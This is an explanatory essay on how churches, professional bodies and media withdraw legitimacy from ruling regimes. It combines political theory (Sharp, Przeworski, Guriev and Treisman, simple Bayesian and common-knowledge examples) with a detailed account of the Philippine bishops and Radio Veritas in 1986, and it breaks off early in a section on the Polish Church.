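# Churches, professions and media withdrawing legitimacy from ruling regimes

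## Why rulers need others to vouch for them

Political legitimacy is the belief that a ruler has the right to rule. The people he governs may hold this belief, as may the soldiers, police and officials who carry out his orders. Most of them rely partly on the judgment of people and bodies they respect, such as a bishops' conference, a medical association or a broadcaster. A legitimator is a person or body whose public word leads others to accept or reject a ruler's right to rule. It withdraws legitimacy when it publicly stops treating a ruler as rightful, whether by statement, resignation, strike or silence. The Catholic bishops of the Philippines did so in 1986, Sudanese doctors and lawyers in several uprisings since 1964, and presenters on Belarusian state television in 2020.

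The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes the normative concept that philosophers often use, on which a legitimate government meets some standard of justification, from a descriptive one, which concerns only what people believe. The descriptive concept goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who traced the belief to tradition, a leader's charisma, or trust in the legality of his rule. Even a cruel ruler can be legitimate in this descriptive sense, which is the one relevant to why regimes survive or fall. The political theorist David Beetham thought Weber's account incomplete. He argued that power is legitimate when the beliefs of the people under it justify it, so their standards matter as well as whether they consider the ruler legitimate. When a bishop denounces a fraudulent election, for example, his listeners usually already believe that fraud is wrong,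 and he tells them that it happened when they were unsure.

Rulers have a practical reason to want people to see them as legitimate. In *Political Legitimacy in Historical Political Economy*, Greif and Rubin (2022) note that it typically takes fewer resources to secure obedience through legitimacy than through coercion. In Chapman University's *How Rulers Rule* (2024), Jared Rubin grants that Mao Zedong's claim that power grows out of the barrel of a gun is sometimes true, but doubts that Americans obey the law only because they fear jail. They also accept norms about who may make law.

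In *Endogenous Political Legitimacy*, Greif and Rubin call legitimators "legitimating agents". In their account, a person's willingness to cooperate with a ruler depends partly on what he thinks other people believe. The ruler and the agents both gain from the arrangement as long as their interests align. When their interests diverge, as they may under a new dynasty, the ruler looks for other agents, and a conflict can follow over who has the standing to confer legitimacy.

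### How vouching differs from labour and force

A bishop's blessing helps a government only if the people who hear it go on to pay their taxes, obey the police or stay at home. Tax collectors and soldiers can raise money or clear a square whatever onlookers think of them. Similarly, a railway strike stops the trains even if nobody respects railway workers, but an archbishop's condemnation has no effect if nobody respects him. A government can use strikebreakers to keep the trains running. It can also appoint a compliant priest, but his support is useful only if the congregation believes him.

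One act can both deprive a government of a service and publicly signal opposition to it. Doctors who strike against a government withhold care and show the public that they oppose the government. Defection, the refusal of soldiers, officials or other servants of a regime to go on obeying it, works the same way. A colonel who publicly refuses to fire on a crowd deprives the regime of his regiment and lets other colonels know that he has refused.

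Étienne de La Boétie in the sixteenth century and David Hume in the eighteenth held that rulers depend on the consent of the ruled. The American political scientist Gene Sharp built on this idea to explain how unarmed people can bring down a government. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) argues that all of a ruler's power comes from the society he governs, and he lists six sources of it. The first is authority, or legitimacy in the eyes of the subjects. The others are the number of people who obey and help, their skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as the habit of obedience or a common faith, material resources, and the sanctions a ruler can apply.

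Sharp gives authority special weight among his six sources of power because he thinks its loss starts the loss of the others. People who reject a ruler's right to command begin to withhold their cooperation. The ruler must then either make concessions or rely more on punishment. Punishment requires police, clerks and soldiers, who are subjects themselves and can also refuse, and it works only on people who fear it enough to resume obeying. Sharp adds that grudging compliance is not enough, because the more closely a regime tries to control a society, the more it needs people to help willingly.

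Sharp argues that refusal works only if it is widespread and continues despite repression. This takes organised bodies, because a ruler can deal with individuals one at a time. Sharp calls these bodies "loci of power" and includes religious groups, occupational groups, villages and voluntary organisations among them. Later writers on nonviolent action speak more often of pillars of support, meaning institutions whose cooperation keeps a ruler in power, such as the army, the civil service or the clergy. The two ideas overlap. A church that blesses the government is a pillar of support, but it becomes a locus of resistance only if it can act on its own. Sharp puts great weight on this independence and expects tyranny where rulers have destroyed it. A legitimator's autonomy is its independence from the regime in money, appointments and organisation.

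Sharp's argument is most useful as a reminder that somebody has to carry out every order. It is less useful for forecasting because it does not specify whose cooperation a particular ruler needs. A government backed by a foreign army, for example, can do without much of its own people's consent.

### Przeworski's objection

Some scholars doubt that legitimacy explains much about dictatorships. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, considers the political scientist Adam Przeworski the most influential of them. Przeworski holds that regimes last because people see no better alternative, whether or not they think the regimes legitimate. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, Przeworski (2022) gives the example of communist Poland, where most people opposed the regime but nobody believed it could fall, because the Soviet Army would not allow it. The number of opponents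 began to matter only when it became clear that the Soviets could not or would not intervene. If that is right, a priest who told Poles that their government had no right to rule changed nothing, because most of them already thought so.

Gerschewski defends the concept of legitimacy by distinguishing three reasons people may go along with an autocracy: they fear it, it has bought them off, or they think it rightful or at least tolerable. He argues that no regime can survive forever on fear and bought support alone. His examples include East Germany, where the gap between official promises and daily life eroded citizens' belief before the state collapsed, and Mexico, where voters kept one party in office for decades until a younger generation with no memory of the stable years removed it in 2000. He concedes that such evidence is anecdotal. Przeworski could also explain both cases by saying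 that East Germans and Mexicans acted when an alternative appeared.

A better reply comes from Przeworski's own 1979 working paper, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, in which he argues that loss of legitimacy is not sufficient to break an authoritarian regime and that liberalisation requires an open split within the ruling bloc. He then asks when a member of that bloc would dare to move. Suppose that a move toward reform succeeds if *k* insiders join it. An insider who moves with at least *k* − 1 others is on the winning side and can expect a reward. If he moves with fewer, he can expect harsh punishment. If he sits still, he keeps his share of power if the move fails but loses it with the old regime if *k* others succeed. Because both courses are risky, his choice depends on what he expects his colleagues to do, and it can change overnight even if his interests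 stay the same.

In such a situation insiders watch for signals. Przeworski lists several, including the approaching death of a founding leader, an economic crisis, foreign pressure and a manifest loss of legitimacy. He writes that the loss of legitimacy becomes a persuasive signal when it is "manifested in a clear message that something will have to be done", so private disaffection does not count. Legitimators issue such messages. A pastoral letter may change a minister's estimate of how many other ministers are about to leave, even if it does not change his opinion of the president. A church or professional body with its own leaders and premises can also directly help make an alternative visible, by hosting talks or lending its name to a challenger.

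Przeworski's objection is therefore compatible with the case for legitimators in many cases. When people see no alternative because they cannot tell whether others are ready to act, a legitimator can supply that information. But this does not help if a foreign army is what rules out an alternative, as it did in Poland for a long time by Przeworski's description.

### What a statement tells people

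Part of this quarrel comes from the word "legitimacy". Marquez (2015) argues in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy* that explanations based on legitimacy conceal quite different accounts of why people obey, and that social scientists should drop the concept and describe the mechanisms instead. The concept is worth keeping, but his advice about mechanisms is good. A legitimator's statement can work in two ways, by telling people something they did not know and by letting them act together on something they already knew.

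For the first, take a citizen who thinks it 50% likely that the ruler stole the last election. There is a bishop who owes the ruler nothing. If the ruler stole the election, the bishop would denounce it with probability 0.8, since he might miss the fraud or lose his nerve. If the election was clean, he would denounce it with probability 0.1, through error or dislike of the winner. The bishop now denounces the election. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the citizen's new belief:

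(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

He should now think there is an 89% chance that the ruler cheated. Out of 100 stolen elections and 100 clean ones, this bishop would denounce 80 of the stolen ones and 10 of the clean ones, so 80 of his 90 denunciations would be correct.

A paid loyalist, such as the editor of a government newspaper, praises the election whether it was stolen or clean, so his praise leaves the citizen still 50% sure that it was clean. An exile who denounces every election the ruler holds is just as uninformative. The listener learns something only from a speaker who would have said something different if the facts had been different. Autonomy matters because a speaker who depends on the regime for his salary or post finds that hard to do.

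The bishop's silence is also evidence. He would stay silent about 20 of the 100 stolen elections and 90 of the clean ones, so a citizen who hears nothing from him, and believes he is free to speak, should lower his estimate of the chance that the election was stolen to 20 in 110, or 18%. An independent bishop therefore helps an honest winner, while a dishonest winner benefits if people wrongly believe the bishop is independent.

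A loyalist's statement is most informative when it goes against the regime. Suppose the editor would denounce only one stolen election in twenty and one clean election in a thousand, because he would lose his job and perhaps his liberty for speaking out. If he denounces this one, the citizen's belief that it was stolen rises to 98%, higher than the bishop could raise it. Economists call this kind of message a costly signal, which people believe because it would not be worth sending if it were false.

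Additional speakers should raise a citizen's confidence only to the extent that they judge independently. If a bar association as reliable as the bishop sends its own observers and reaches the same verdict, the two denunciations together also bring the citizen's confidence above 98%. It should stay at 89% if the lawyers are only repeating what the bishop told them.

### What a statement lets people do together

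People often know that their ruler is a fraud and still do nothing. Suppose 70 out of 100 people oppose their ruler. Each will march only if he expects at least 40 others to join him, because the police will beat a small crowd but hesitate before a large one. If all 70 marched, each would have 69 companions, which is more than enough. But if each expects the others to stay home, they all stay home, and their expectation proves correct.

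Informing each person privately would not solve this problem. If each of the 70 received a sealed letter with the true figure, he would know that he belonged to a majority, but not whether the others had received a letter too. A neighbour without one might still think himself nearly alone. Even if he learned that they had all received one, he might wonder whether they knew that he had. The 70 lack common knowledge, a fact that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know. A statement read from the pulpits on a Sunday morning can create common knowledge even if it contains no news about the ruler, because each listener sees his neighbours listening.

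Whether people march then depends on how many opponents hear the statement. A march needs at least 41 people to hold together. If only 35 of the 70 opponents hear the bishop, each can count on at most 34 others, so nobody marches. A regime therefore has reason to cut off a broadcast even if it tells listeners nothing new. Common knowledge of discontent makes a march possible but not certain, because 70 people who all know that they are opponents may still expect one another to stay home. A statement that names a day and a place does more to bring them out.

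Rulers work hard to prevent common knowledge of this kind. Przeworski tells a Polish joke about a party meeting on the dangers of American imperialism. Everyone has given an opinion except Comrade Kowalski. When the secretary presses him, he says that he has an opinion but does not know if he agrees with it. In Przeworski's reading, the secretary does not care what the comrades believe and is showing them that their beliefs make no difference to how they must act. When everyone recites the same praise, nobody can tell how many of the others mean it. This is also a disadvantage for the regime, which cannot tell either. When a body that has always joined in stops doing so, everybody present notices and sees that the others have noticed too.

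A speaker needs a reputation for speaking independently to inform people, but to coordinate them he needs an audience whose members know that the others are listening. A bishop who confides in one parishioner may inform him fully without coordinating anyone.

### Buying or silencing the informed few

In *How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman base a theory of modern dictatorship on the first mechanism. In their model, a dictator is either competent or incompetent, and only a small informed elite can tell which. The public has to infer his competence from its own living standards, from state propaganda and from what the elite says through independent media. Living standards are an imperfect guide because luck also affects them. If enough people conclude that the dictator is incompetent, they overthrow him. The elite would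 also like to be rid of an incompetent dictator but is too small to remove him without the public.

A dictator can spend money on better propaganda, on bribing the elite to keep quiet, on censoring what it says, or on police. The public pays for all of these through higher taxes or poorer services, and it thinks less of its ruler when it feels poorer. Propaganda still has some effect on people who know he has a motive to lie, because a competent ruler can show his competence for free, while an incompetent one must pay to fake it and sometimes prefers to spend the money elsewhere.

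The model has two kinds of stable outcome, one in which the dictator buys off the elite and one in which he censors it. Both can exist under the same conditions because members of the elite have to coordinate on a strategy. Where both exist, the dictator is more likely to survive if he buys off the elite. Guriev and Treisman cite Morocco, whose monarchy has long preferred patronage, as a real example of the first outcome, and Iran, which has some of the world's tightest internet controls, as an example of the second. Open violence is mostly a last resort in the model, and it damages the dictator's reputation because it shows the public that his other methods have failed. The published version, *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020), gives the theory its usual name.

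The same model can describe an army, with generals and ministers as the informed few and junior officers and soldiers as the public. This is useful because Przeworski cites a count in which only about one in eight breakdowns of authoritarian regimes came from mass protest. The model explains why a ruler would pay a broadcaster to hide his failures. But it leaves out coordination among protesters, so it does little to explain why he would fear a broadcast of what everyone already knows.

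Some of the evidence fits. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) use Gallup's world polling to show that highly educated people in authoritarian states tend to be more critical of their government than their compatriots are, the reverse of the pattern in democracies. They also collected records of political killings under non-democratic leaders who lasted at least five years. Of those who took power in the 1980s, 62% averaged more than ten killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. This decline does not show that managing information keeps dictators in office, and Guriev and Treisman name other likely causes of the decline, including the human rights movement and the end of the Cold War.

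Przeworski is unpersuaded. He knows of no case in which manipulating information saved an autocrat who would otherwise have fallen. He also remarks that Chinese peasants who have moved into city flats, and whose incomes double every five years, do not need to be told that they are better off. This criticism is a little unfair to the model, in which the public judges the dictator partly by living standards. But the model's dictator can only move money around and cannot learn to govern better, as real dictators sometimes do.

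A ruler who pays for support gains more from it if the public doesn't know about the payment. Suppose he secretly pays the bishop in the earlier example to say nothing about a stolen election. Citizens who still think the bishop is independent will take his silence as evidence that the election was fair, and their suspicion falls to 18%. Once they learn of the payment, they can infer nothing from his silence, and their suspicion returns to 50%. Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief in Peru, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations bribes of a million dollars or more to slant their coverage. When an aide proposed death threats against one television magnate, Montesinos refused. "Remember why Pinochet had his problems," he said. "We will not be so clumsy." Instead, he had the man stripped of his Peruvian citizenship, so the law against foreign ownership of the media barred him from owning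 his station.

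## The Philippines, 1986: the bishops' statement and the Church's radio

Ferdinand Marcos became president of the Philippines in 1965 and ruled as a dictator from 1972. He fell in February 1986, less than three weeks after an election that his supporters had rigged. During those weeks the country's Catholic bishops declared that a government which held power by fraud had no moral basis. Marcos's defence minister and acting chief of staff then mutinied, and the archbishop of Manila went on the Church's radio station to ask civilians to protect the mutineers. At least four-fifths of Filipinos were Catholic, if only nominally, so the bishops could reach most of the country from the pulpit, though they had taken a long time to use that power against Marcos.

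### Critical collaboration

Marcos declared martial law in September 1972. Five days later the administrative council of the Catholic Bishops' Conference of the Philippines issued a letter in which it recognised the government's right to protect national security and asked the public to stay calm and obey the law. The Filipino priest Robredillo, in *Challenges of the Times and the CBCP's Responses*, describes the conference as generally silent for the next three years. The matters it did raise with the government mostly concerned the Church's own affairs, such as closed radio stations and priests in trouble with the authorities.

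The bishops were also divided. In 1976, when Marcos held a referendum under martial law, the leaders of the bishops' conference told Catholics they had a moral duty to vote, but 14 bishops signed a declaration calling the referendum "a vicious farce". Many voters boycotted it. Marcos retaliated against the Church with deportations, raids, arrests of lay workers and the closure of radio stations. Robredillo suspects that Marcos had noticed the split.

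From 1977 the bishops were more united. Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, called their policy "critical collaboration". The bishops condemned particular abuses but kept dealing with the government and did not yet question its right to rule. They became more critical in February 1983, when they issued a pastoral letter on arbitrary arrests, torture and corruption. That year they also left the committee through which they had dealt with the army.

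In August 1983 an assassin killed the opposition leader Benigno Aquino as he returned from exile. An official commission held senior officers responsible, including the chief of staff, Fabian Ver. Thompson and Agojo (2024), in *How Much Opposition to Aggrandizers?*, count two and a half years of nearly continuous protest before Marcos fell. The bishops had already begun to change course before the murder, but after it they attacked the system as well as its abuses. In July 1984 they demanded the repeal of the constitutional amendment that let Marcos legislate by decree.

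### Instructions before the vote

In November 1985 Marcos announced an early presidential election, which the legislature set for 7 February. His opponent was Corazon Aquino, the widow of the murdered Benigno Aquino. On 28 December Sin and six other bishops issued a letter on how to behave during the election. They discouraged Catholics from taking money for their votes, but told those who took it that they need not vote as agreed, because "no one is obliged to fulfill an evil contract".

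This was useful advice in a country where many people feel bound to repay a favour. The main evidence on the election is the National Democratic Institute and National Republican Institute's *A Path to Democratic Renewal*, the report of 44 observers from 19 countries. The observers met voters who admitted taking money from Marcos's party and said they had voted for Aquino anyway. In some places, party workers tried to prevent this by giving voters a sheet of carbon paper to put under the ballot and paying them when they brought back the copy.

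The whole bishops' conference followed with a letter dated 25 January, "We Must Obey God Rather Than Men". Besides telling Catholics to vote and to guard the count, the bishops addressed the people who would run the election. They told teachers, who staffed the polling stations, that they trusted their integrity and knew many of them had refused bribes. They told soldiers and police that they owed allegiance to the flag and the people, "not to any particular individual or political group". Marcos had appointed every member of the Commission on Elections (Comelec), but the bishops told election officials that they were servants of the people no matter who had appointed them, and that they owed the people their *utang na loob*, or debt of gratitude.

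Sharp's point that somebody has to carry out every order applies to election fraud, which needs clerks to alter returns and armed men to frighten voters. The bishops told these people before the election that they could refuse, and did so publicly, sometimes to their faces. The Christian Science Monitor's *Philippine Catholic Church issues sharp warning against election fraud* describes a reading of the letter in Manila Cathedral with Comelec's chairman, Victorino Savellano, in the congregation. During the Mass, Sin urged Comelec to grant the request of a citizens' group, Namfrel, apparently to make its own count of the votes. Savellano said afterwards that he did not know what demands the cardinal meant, and left with five armed bodyguards.

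### Two counts and a walkout

Business people had founded Namfrel, the National Citizens' Movement for Free Elections, before the legislative elections of 1984. In 1986 it fielded more than 500,000 volunteers, who collected a signed tally from each polling station they could reach and added up the results independently of Comelec.

By Sunday evening, two days after the polls closed, Comelec had results from 28% of precincts and showed Marcos ahead by 150,000 votes. Namfrel had results from 46% and showed Aquino ahead by 750,000. Two honest counts could differ this way if they started in different places, but that does not explain the figures from Ilocos Norte, Marcos's home province. The legislature's official canvass gave Aquino 718 votes there from 99% of the precincts, although Namfrel had already found 1,937 votes for her in 29% of them.

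Namfrel's figures were good evidence of fraud but did not prove that Aquino had won. Namfrel counted 69% of precincts, where Aquino led by 715,045 votes out of 14.3 million. The legislature canvassed about 20.15 million votes. If that total was right, Marcos could have overtaken her with a little over 56% of the 5.86 million votes that Namfrel had missed. This was conceivable, since local officials had shut Namfrel out of four whole provinces, including Marcos's stronghold of Quirino. But votes cast and counted without Namfrel present are poor evidence of what people wanted.

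That Sunday, 9 February, some of the technicians running Comelec's computers walked out. Bantayog ng mga Bayani's *Comelec Walkout of 1986* puts their number at 35, of whom 30 were women. They worked for the government's National Computer Center, according to one of their leaders in The LaSallian's *Justice of no color* (2022). Their printouts had Aquino slightly ahead while the public tally board had Marcos leading, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Counters claim proof of fraud*. The technicians took the program disks, data disks and security codes, which stopped the official count for hours. They then drove to a church in the Baclaran district and spoke to reporters at half past one in the morning. The American senator John Kerry, who was at the scene, said they were "very frightened", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Vote Fraud Mars Philippines Election*.

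Their manager, Pedro Baraoidan, said the technicians had not known that he changed the system on Saturday evening to speed up the count by accepting telegrams that summarised many precincts at once. He also thought they had planned the walkout, because hecklers and a crowd of journalists were waiting for it. A Comelec committee accepted his account without hearing the technicians, who were in hiding. Their spokeswoman, Linda Kapunan, had a political connection through her husband, one of the dissident officers who later plotted against Marcos.

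The two institutes' observers thought the walkout supported their belief that Comelec's figures were unreliable, but noted that it was not statistical evidence. That seems right, because the technicians saw a discrepancy but did not know its cause. They were persuasive because they were on the government's payroll and had a good deal to lose. In a statement that Rappler later reprinted, the technicians gave "a basic professional reason" for leaving and did not endorse Aquino.

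### The statement of 13 February

Sin called the bishops to Manila on Thursday 13 February. The Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Bishops Assail Fraud, Urge Nonviolent Protest* reported two days of bitter debate behind closed doors, with shouting between activists and conservatives. Only 62 of the 110 bishops attended, though Church officials said all 110 had agreed beforehand to let the meeting speak for them. Pope John Paul II sent a message that read only, "I am with you." At 2:30 on Friday morning Imelda Marcos, the president's wife, came to the compound where the bishops were staying and begged them to publish nothing about the election. They released their statement later that day.

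The bishops' statement begins with a factual finding that the polls were "unparalleled in the fraudulence of their conduct." It condemns four abuses in particular: the scrambling of voters' lists, which kept huge numbers of people from voting; vote-buying that exploited the poor; the alteration of returns after the votes were counted; and violence that made fear decisive for many voters.

The bishops wrote that taking or keeping power by fraud is tantamount to seizing it by force, and that a government that does so "has no moral basis" and cannot command the citizens' allegiance. They conceded that it was still "a government in possession of power", but said it therefore had a duty to right the wrong on which it rested. If it refused, the people had a serious moral obligation to make it do so, and would share the guilt if they did nothing. The bishops ruled out bloodshed, which they called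 fratricidal strife, leaving "active resistance of evil by peaceful means".

The bishops' conclusion about Marcos did not depend on Aquino having won. If the fraud was bad enough to hide the true result, he had no mandate, whoever had more votes. The statement named neither candidate, though Bishop Jesus Varela acknowledged, "We did not name Marcos, but it is obvious." When reporters asked why the Church did not back Aquino's claim to victory, the Manila bishop Teodoro Bacani replied, "You don't just declare a president by a moral estimate." Yet the bishops also wrote that they were "morally certain" that the people's will for change had shown itself, which was close to Aquino's own language.

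Marcos told an American interviewer that the bishops had now shown they had been for the opposition all along. He had some grounds for saying so, since a bishop co-chaired Namfrel, parishes had collected money for it, and some priests and nuns openly supported Aquino's party. But the bishops' record does not suggest that they would have denounced his victory no matter how he won, as the exile in the earlier example would. They had been patient with him for a decade, and even after this election they argued for two days before agreeing on what to say.

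Catholics also disagreed about whether bishops should make such judgments. In his June 1986 *Letter of John Paul II to the Bishops of the Philippines*, John Paul II wrote that the Church's mission was spiritual and that it should not take political positions or join partisan conflicts. He did not mention the February statement, and he gave thanks that the crisis had passed without the violence people had feared. But Eleanor Dionisio, a researcher at a Church institute in Manila, writes in the Inquirer's *Valentine's Day gift from the bishops* that the Vatican reprimanded the bishops' conference for the statement.

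Dionisio heard the first public reading of the statement on the evening of 14 February. She was standing with hundreds of others on a university football field, at a wake Mass for Evelio Javier, an opposition politician whom gunmen had killed three days earlier. She already believed that Marcos was stealing the election, so she can have learned little about him from the statement. She remembers that it lifted her despair. She also remembers the crowd applauding at the end, which made their agreement common knowledge.

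At 11:27 on the night of Saturday 15 February, the majority from Marcos's party in the legislature proclaimed him the winner. The next morning, priests across the country were to read out the statement at Mass, telling Catholics that a government like his had no claim on their allegiance.

The bishops left the choice of action to each community, asking its members to form their own judgment of the election and, if they agreed with the bishops, to decide together what to do. They offered the Namfrel volunteers, the computer technicians and the journalists of Radio Veritas, the Church's station, as examples, and asked whether others of conscience in the government and the army would stand up too. The Los Angeles Times found the Church still looking for specific measures. Aquino proposed some that Sunday, when she told a huge rally to boycott banks, businesses and media belonging to Marcos and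 his friends. The peso and share prices fell. When the last of the international observers left on 19 February, the country still seemed headed for months of internal strife, with the communist guerrillas most likely to gain.

### 22 to 25 February

The crisis began inside the government, where Juan Ponce Enrile, the defence minister, had been plotting a coup with a group of officers called the Reform the Armed Forces Movement. On Saturday 22 February he learned that Marcos's men had found out. That afternoon he withdrew to Camp Aguinaldo, the defence headquarters on EDSA, an avenue in Manila, and General Fidel Ramos, the acting chief of staff, took up his post in Camp Crame across the road. They had a few hundred soldiers.

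At about 6:45 p.m., Enrile and Ramos told reporters that they had broken with Marcos. The White House spokesman Larry Speakes (1986) repeated their reasons in *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Internal Situation*. Enrile said that the regime did not have the people's mandate and that he personally knew of massive vote-rigging. Ramos said, "I am bothered by my conscience."

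Enrile was one of Marcos's oldest associates, but his admission of fraud was a weaker signal than the government editor's denunciation in the earlier example, because he expected arrest and no longer had a position to protect. His appeal to the will of the people and Ramos's appeal to conscience resembled what the bishops had been saying for eight days. Whether or not the bishops had influenced them, the two men could now describe a failed coup as an act of duty in terms that most Filipinos had recently heard in church.

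Around nine o'clock Sin went on Radio Veritas and asked people to go to the camps, support the two men and bring them food. UP Diliman's *EDSA People Power Revolution* (2024) describes his call as an effort to help protect the officers who had defected. Benigno Aquino's brother Agapito made a similar appeal on the same station. Thousands of people were on EDSA by midnight.

The Church could make this call because it had its own station. The bishops had wanted one since 1949 so that they could speak freely on any moral question, and Radio Veritas opened in 1969. In 1986 the government and Marcos's friends owned all five television stations and most of the more than 130 radio stations. Radio reached many places that television did not.

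Before dawn on Sunday 23 February, armed men wrecked Radio Veritas's main transmitter, north of Manila. The station carried on with a weaker one until that failed in the evening. Around midnight its announcer June Keithley began broadcasting from another station. The broadcasts encouraged people and also reported where troops were moving, so that crowds could get there first. This practical help to the uprising did not depend on people's reverence for the station.

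On Sunday afternoon a column of marines in armoured vehicles advanced towards the camps. By now the crowd was enormous, and people sat or knelt in the road, among them nuns saying the rosary. The marines' commander threatened to drive through them but eventually turned back. Early on Monday riot police cleared one approach with tear gas. At about six o'clock a squadron of military helicopters flew to Camp Crame. The crews could have attacked the camp, but they landed and joined the rebels.

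Later that morning, after Enrile had left Camp Aguinaldo to join Ramos, marines inside the camp had their guns trained on Camp Crame and received orders to fire. Their commander, Colonel Braulio Balbas, stalled by saying he was still positioning the guns. Meanwhile, rebel soldiers captured the government television station and cut Marcos off mid-broadcast.

On the morning of Tuesday 25 February, Aquino took the oath of office, and at about noon Marcos held his own inauguration. That evening American helicopters took him from the palace, and he went into exile in Hawaii.

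It is hard to know why so many soldiers disobeyed. The January letter had told them that they owed nothing to any one man. Some of the rebel officers had tried to spread a similar message through "prayer-seminars" on honest elections, though many commanders kept the seminars off their bases. The sight of nuns in front of his vehicle could make a marine hesitate whether or not he had read the letter. Soldiers also had to guess who would win, and each unit that changed sides made it safer for the next to do so, as Przeworski's account would predict.

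### How much was the Church's doing

Marcos would probably have stayed in power through February without the mutiny, since he still commanded the army eight days after the bishops' statement became public. The mutiny would probably have failed without the crowd. Robredillo says that Marcos had built up the armed forces to more than 275,000 within eight years of declaring martial law, and a small part of them could have overrun two camps held by a few hundred men.

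Filipinos had been demonstrating since 1983, and many who hated Marcos would have come to watch a mutiny against him even without the Church's urging. But they had good reason to distrust the mutineers. Enrile had been defence minister throughout martial law, and his soldiers had arrested the opposition's friends. When Sin asked people to protect him, he was vouching for a man whom much of his audience regarded as an enemy. Few others could have done that in a single evening. Sin also gave people a place to go and a reason to go there at once, which the bishops' statement had not done. The political scientist Dan Slater attributes the uprising largely to the independence of religious leaders like Sin.

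The Church had helped to recruit Namfrel's volunteers, so Namfrel's count is not really a rival explanation. The count gave the bishops much stronger grounds for alleging fraud. If the bishops had not spoken out, Namfrel's figures would have remained one of two sets of numbers in a dispute that few citizens could check.

Washington followed events more than it led them. On 15 February Reagan (1986), in *Statement on the Presidential Election in the Philippines*, blamed the fraud largely on the ruling party but still asked both sides to work together. Speakes did not say that the fraud was extreme enough to undermine the election's legitimacy until the 22nd, after Enrile and Ramos had resigned. Early on the 25th Senator Paul Laxalt, a friend of Reagan's, advised Marcos by telephone to make a clean break. By then Marcos had lost much of his army, so the advice probably affected how he left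 more than whether he did. Washington's restraint mattered more than its advice. The United States was Marcos's patron and had large bases in the country, but it did not use its forces to save him, so the obstacle that Przeworski saw in communist Poland was missing.

### The bishops in 2022

In 2022 Ferdinand Marcos Jr, the dictator's son, was leading the race for president, and many Filipinos had seen social media posts that made his father's rule look like a golden age. On 25 February, the 36th anniversary of the uprising, the bishops' conference again spoke against a Marcos, with a pastoral letter against "radical distortions" of the history of martial law. The letter described the human rights abuses, corruption and economic decline of those years.

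As in 1986, the bishops did not name their target. Rappler (2022) asked the conference's president, Bishop Pablo Virgilio David, whether Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s supporters might think the letter was about them. "If they feel alluded to, then it might be true," he answered in Filipino. He told Filipinos not to vote for liars. The bishops were better organised this time. Regional groups exchanged drafts with a central committee, and a special assembly of all the bishops approved the text. Many priests, nuns and individual bishops went further and endorsed Marcos's closest rival, Leni Robredo.

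Ferdinand Marcos Jr. won in May 2022 with nearly 59% of the vote. The bishops' letter may have changed some minds, but not nearly enough, partly because it concerned events that younger voters could not remember. In 1986 the bishops were judging an election in which their listeners had voted a week earlier, and many of those listeners had found their names missing from the voter list or seen vote-buying. In 2022 the bishops were asking people to trust the Church and older relatives over other accounts of the distant past.

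The letter also did not identify a wrong for Catholics to resist. The bishops' argument in 1986 started from the belief, which Marcos himself claimed to share, that a president must win an honest election. His son was a candidate in a competitive election. Thompson and Agojo argue that Philippine presidents have faced strong opposition when they could not plausibly claim to rule democratically. They mainly contrast the elder Marcos with Rodrigo Duterte, president from 2016 to 2022. Duterte's war on drugs killed thousands of people, and Bishop David was among its leading critics, but in a June 2019 survey 82% of Filipinos said they were satisfied with it. David had to persuade his listeners that their own standard was wrong, whereas a bishop who condemns a fraud can appeal to a standard they already hold.

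Marcos Jr was still president at the uprising's fortieth anniversary. *Bishops stress remembrance, response to challenges on the Rosary Revolution's 40th anniversary* (Digal, 2026) reports a letter dated 15 February 2026 in which the bishops said that the dictatorship had fallen through "quiet perseverance" and collective faith, an account that gives little credit to Enrile's soldiers. Of the years afterwards, the bishops wrote, "We failed to take full responsibility for nation-building," and they confessed to complacency and complicity in corruption. Thompson and Agojo cite research that helps to explain the failure. In 1986 the Church's leaders and their allies in big business had wanted to end arbitrary repression and extreme corruption, but had paid little attention to poverty or social reform. In 2026 the bishops asked Congress for a law against political dynasties.

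## Poland, 1956-1989: the Church as a rival authority and a mediator

Nearly everyone in Poland was Catholic, and most of the clergy detested communism. But from 1956 the bishops had an understanding with the ruling communists, the Polish United Workers' Party. They accepted the Party's rule, and it let them run their own Church. Over the next three decades they often criticised the government, and many parishes sheltered its opponents. Yet the country's senior bishop asked the public to stay calm when strikes shook the regime in August 1980, and again when it imposed martial law in December 1981. The Polish bishops never declared that their government had no moral basis, as the Filipino bishops did in 1986.

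### The truce and what the Church kept

In 1950 Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński, Poland's primate (its senior bishop), signed an agreement recognising the communists' right to govern. In *Poland's Church on the Road to Gdansk*, Tomsky thinks he did so to save religious teaching in schools, the Catholic University of Lublin and the Church's control of its seminaries and appointments. In 1953 the government decreed that it could appoint bishops. Wyszyński answered that he would sooner leave posts empty than give them to unworthy men. The authorities arrested him and made the other bishops swear loyalty to the state.

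Władysław Gomułka, who became Party leader in 1956, needed to heal this rift. He released Wyszyński and agreed that the state could veto the Church's candidates for high office but not choose them. The historian Brian Porter, in the Center for History and New Media's *Catholic Church in Poland*, writes that the rest of the truce was informal, with the state ending its open assault on religion if the clergy stayed out of politics and accepted communist rule as legitimate. Porter thinks the arrangement lasted because each side knew it could not defeat the other.

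The government soon went back to harassing the Church by administrative means. Officials taxed its collections heavily, rated seminaries as luxury hotels, drafted seminarians into the army and refused to allow parishes in the new industrial towns. When they obstructed religious teaching in schools, Wyszyński moved the lessons to churches and parish halls. In the diocese of Przemyśl, peasants pretended to put up farm buildings but built more than a hundred churches without permission, and their bishop often came at night to consecrate the churches.

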